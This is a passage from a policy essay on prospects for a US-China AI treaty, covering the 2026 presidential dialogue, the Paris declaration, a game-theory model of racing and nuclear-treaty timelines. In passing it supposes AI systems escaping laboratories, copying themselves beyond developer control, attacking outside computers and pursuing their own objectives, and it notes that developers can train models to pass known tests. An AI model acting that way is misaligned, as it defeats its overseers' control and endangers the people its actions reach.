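Vocabulary also makes agreement harder. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump has decided American documents will call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. An American official using this term could read a proposal to ban superintelligence as a proposal to ban AI. Any draft treaty would have to define what it bans without relying on the word "superintelligence".

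### The Chinese case

Fu Cong objected to countries forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to promote open-source models instead, as China does. His complaint applies to several of the treaty designs, which would ask China to accept rules that others had written partly to contain it. Belfield expected his agency to consist of American allies, and Chips for Peace would keep chips from states outside the agreement.

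China's support for open models also serves its own interests, because they win users for Chinese developers and make American export controls less effective.

Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. For the most capable models, Xi's position is hard to reconcile with China's policy on open models, since a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of what people do with it. China could sign a treaty on testing and incident reports without changing that policy, but not one modelled on the NPT's promise to keep a technology from spreading.

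### What the two presidents agreed

Trump and Xi had earlier talks to build on. American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looks ahead to the new dialogue, called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached so far. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed.

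Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart an official dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. The presidents met again in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports differ on what they agreed to.

| Reported agreement | Who reports it | What it commits them to |
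|---|---|---|
| A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Further talks |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Setting up the channel, with no stated duty to use it |
| Humans involved in any major military action that uses AI | Bessent, in a television interview after Shenzhen | Unclear, since the Chinese readout doesn't mention it |
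| "Minimum guardrails" for AI safety | One financial news site, November | Unknown, since neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent mentions it |

The incident channel is the best documented. The Korea Times quotes the White House on it, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced it, along with faster work on military crisis communications. However, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Trump had ruled out anything stronger, writing on the morning of the September talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

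Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two countries share ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is much vaguer. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" among areas for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than one specifically for AI.

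The claim that the US and Chinese leaders agreed on AI "guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and it fits poorly with other coverage from that day. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. The claim is too weak to count as evidence of an agreement.

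Bessent's statement about military decisions deserves more weight because he had just returned from Shenzhen with the president and described the agreement in some detail. If China confirms the agreement, it would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to other major military operations. But it would govern only how armed forces use AI, so each side could keep building more powerful systems. It would also be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what a machine recommended.

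Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new curbs could strain the improved relationship. Bessent saw no conflict between competing on AI and agreeing on its military use. He may be right about a narrow agreement on military use, but the proposed treaties would limit the competition itself.

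### The Paris declaration and the middle powers

Countries without leading AI companies could be harmed by an accident or attack that begins elsewhere, and a decision in Washington can cut them off from the best models, as happened to foreign users of Mythos and Fable 5. This helps to explain why their leaders ask for both control of AI and access to it. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the General Assembly that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred cooperation.

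On 9 November President Macron brought some of these governments together with AI companies. Six governments and ten companies signed the resulting declaration that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, bringing the number of governments to nine, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch version omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI, and adds "verification" to a list of urgent priorities.

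The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and develop rapid alert systems. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training and internal use.

These promises go further than the September call, mainly because companies made some of them, but they have large gaps. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, which excludes stolen copies and published weights. Companies also agreed to comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds no obligations in a country without standards. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and that it sets no shared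 limits on risk. Two companies could therefore get the same alarming result from the same test and respond in opposite ways.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Bessent took part in the discussion. Britain will have another chance to involve both countries when it leads the G20 in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global principles and standards for AI.

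Middle powers have one source of leverage. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the machines that make the most advanced chips, and both the Netherlands and Japan signed in Paris. In principle, they could refuse to supply chipmakers in countries that reject safety rules. That would be an extraordinary step against the United States, which helps defend both countries, and it would not affect chips already in use.

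### Companies and campaigners

Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for rules while their companies kept developing more powerful models. Miotti quotes Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's survival and saying that OpenAI is, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company".

The head of an AI company could keep building AI and sincerely want a rule that stops everyone, without being hypocritical. A company that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to its rivals, and the danger would remain. But the company heads mostly asked for weaker rules, such as common tests, better disclosure of incidents and a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, which would all let the race continue. A company could want these rules because it fears catastrophe, or because they are easy to follow and make it look responsible. Support for an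 enforceable limit on its own training runs would be much stronger evidence that it fears catastrophe.

Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and helped to draft the global compute cap, wants a ban on superintelligence. He argued in June 2026 that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives rather than serve as a tool, and that nobody knows how to keep control of one. Even if one company found a method, he thought, another could still go ahead without it. He concluded that no country has an interest in superintelligence being built, even by itself. In his view, the United States should prohibit it at home, as Senator Sanders's bill would, and then negotiate an international ban that members enforce through inspections, export controls and sanctions.

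If Miotti's premises about control are right, his conclusion follows fairly naturally. But governments don't yet accept those premises, and he concedes that there is minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation. He replies that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is weak evidence for a treaty, because its first 25 years came before the NPT took effect.

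His evidence of political support is better. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both backed the autumn 2025 call for a prohibition. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the risk of extinction and called for binding limits. This coalition is unusually broad, but it doesn't include the US or Chinese government, whose consent matters most.

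### Whether both sides would rather stop

Two governments can see the same danger and still race. It depends on how each ranks the outcomes. Suppose a government values them like this:

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **It races** | 4 | 1 |

Suppose racing to develop AI is worth 4 to a government and holding back is worth 3 if its rival holds back, while racing is worth 1 and holding back 0 if its rival races. The government will then race whatever it expects its rival to do. If its rival has the same preferences, both will race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Only a reliable penalty for racing worth more than 1 would change their choice.

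Now suppose the government decides that winning the race is itself dangerous, so that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. If *q* is the chance that its rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one half. A treaty between two such governments would need good verification to keep each confident that the other is holding back, but it wouldn't need heavy punishments.

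American statements fit the 4 much better than the 2. Bessent's argument that America's lead is the best defence makes sense only if racing ahead is safer than stopping together. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. A government that believes this will see a mutual halt as giving up a winning position.

Chinese statements sound more favourable to a treaty than American ones, but a country that is behind has a reason to want mutual limits even if it doesn't fear AI, because they keep the leader from extending its lead. The Soviet Union proposed banning atomic weapons in 1946, when it had none. An offer to open a large data centre to inspection, or to hold back an open model that failed a safety test, would be stronger evidence that China would accept limits. Neither the Chinese readout from Shenzhen nor Bessent's account mentions a limit on training runs.

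Governments' preferences can change. According to RAND, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and a serious AI accident or a Chinese model that matched the best American ones might have a similar effect. But there is less trust now than there was then in at least one respect, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons has expired.

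### Time to negotiate

Barrot's comparison with the atom is less encouraging about speed than he may have intended. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up the commission that failed to agree on the Baruch Plan. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously backed an Irish proposal for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The NPT took effect in March 1970. If an AI treaty started in December 2026 and took as long as various parts of this history, it would be ready at very different times:

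| Nuclear precedent | Time taken | Date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| First UN resolution to the NPT in force | 24 years | Early 2051 |
| Irish resolution to the NPT in force | 8 years | Early 2035 |
| Serious talks on the NPT to its entry into force | About 5 years | Around the end of 2031 |
| NPT's opening for signature to its entry into force | 20 months | August 2028 |
| Final talks on the 1963 test ban to its entry into force | 3 months | March 2027 |

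The 1963 nuclear test ban is a hopeful precedent for an AI treaty. That July, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. But they had been negotiating since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the previous October. They couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out, which also helped them finish quickly. An AI treaty that banned large training runs couldn't make a similar exception, because the training runs themselves are hard to inspect.

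In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Its forecasters put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If these forecasts are right, a treaty that was ready for signature today and took as long as the NPT to come into force would arrive after such AI.

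In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI's abilities will keep growing quickly, but expect its effects to come more slowly because people and organisations will take much longer to adapt. This would give governments more time to deal with many harms. It would help less with a ceiling on compute, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve, even if hospitals and banks have not yet adopted the resulting systems.

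Miotti also argues for haste because he thinks that within a few years, building a superintelligence could take so few chips that nobody could monitor it, and small groups might manage it. Ansari roughly estimates that the chip industry will become less concentrated between 2032 and 2036, which suggests slightly more time. On that estimate, a treaty that took five years to agree would have between a few months and about five years in which its main method of verification worked well.

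All these forecasts are uncertain, and a government that doubts the early ones can reasonably worry about signing a bad treaty in a hurry. The better response is to draft the text and build the inspection equipment now, and decide later whether to sign. That preparation might be the only way to have a treaty at all if the early forecasts are right, and little is wasted if they are wrong.

### Smaller first steps

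Incident notification is the most promising place to start, because the United States and China have already accepted it in principle. It would also help both countries avoid a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank, China might think the United States had attacked it deliberately unless someone told it otherwise.

Only five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. It took effect a month later and is a good precedent for AI. The AI channel has no such obligation yet. Negotiators could require notice within 24 hours if a model breaks into outside computers, copies itself beyond its developer's control, or has its weights stolen. That rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

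However, a government can report an incident only after learning of it. Even New York's 72-hour deadline for companies would be too slow, so the United States would need a faster national rule before it could keep a 24-hour promise to China. Governments would also be tempted to hide incidents that revealed a secret project or an embarrassing weakness. The duty would work best for accidents that outsiders would probably notice anyway.

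**Shared testing** could begin with the United States and China sharing their methods, as Bessent suggests. They could then run the same tests on their own models and compare results, and perhaps one day test each other's models, with each step revealing more than the last. Comparing results would show whether American and Chinese experts see the same dangers, which would be useful to know before negotiating limits. But a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them, so the countries would have to keep some tests secret. They would also have to decide in advance what a bad result would require them to do, which the Paris signatories have not done.

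A treaty among willing states is the most ambitious option that doesn't need American or Chinese consent. The governments behind the September call and the Paris declaration could make testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection legally binding on one another. They could also require the same of any company that sells AI in their countries, as the EU already partly does. Leading American companies would find it hard to ignore a market that included the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada.

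A treaty without the United States and China could not stop the largest training runs, because few of those take place in other countries. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is similarly limited. It took effect in January 2021 without any nuclear-armed members, and none has joined since, so it can do little about the weapons themselves. The NPT took effect without China and France, which joined only in 1992, but its terms required the United States and the Soviet Union to ratify it first. An AI treaty among willing states would be more useful if its members wrote it for others to join later, with inspection rules that the United States and China could accept and a standing offer to negotiate the limits on training that only those two can make effective.
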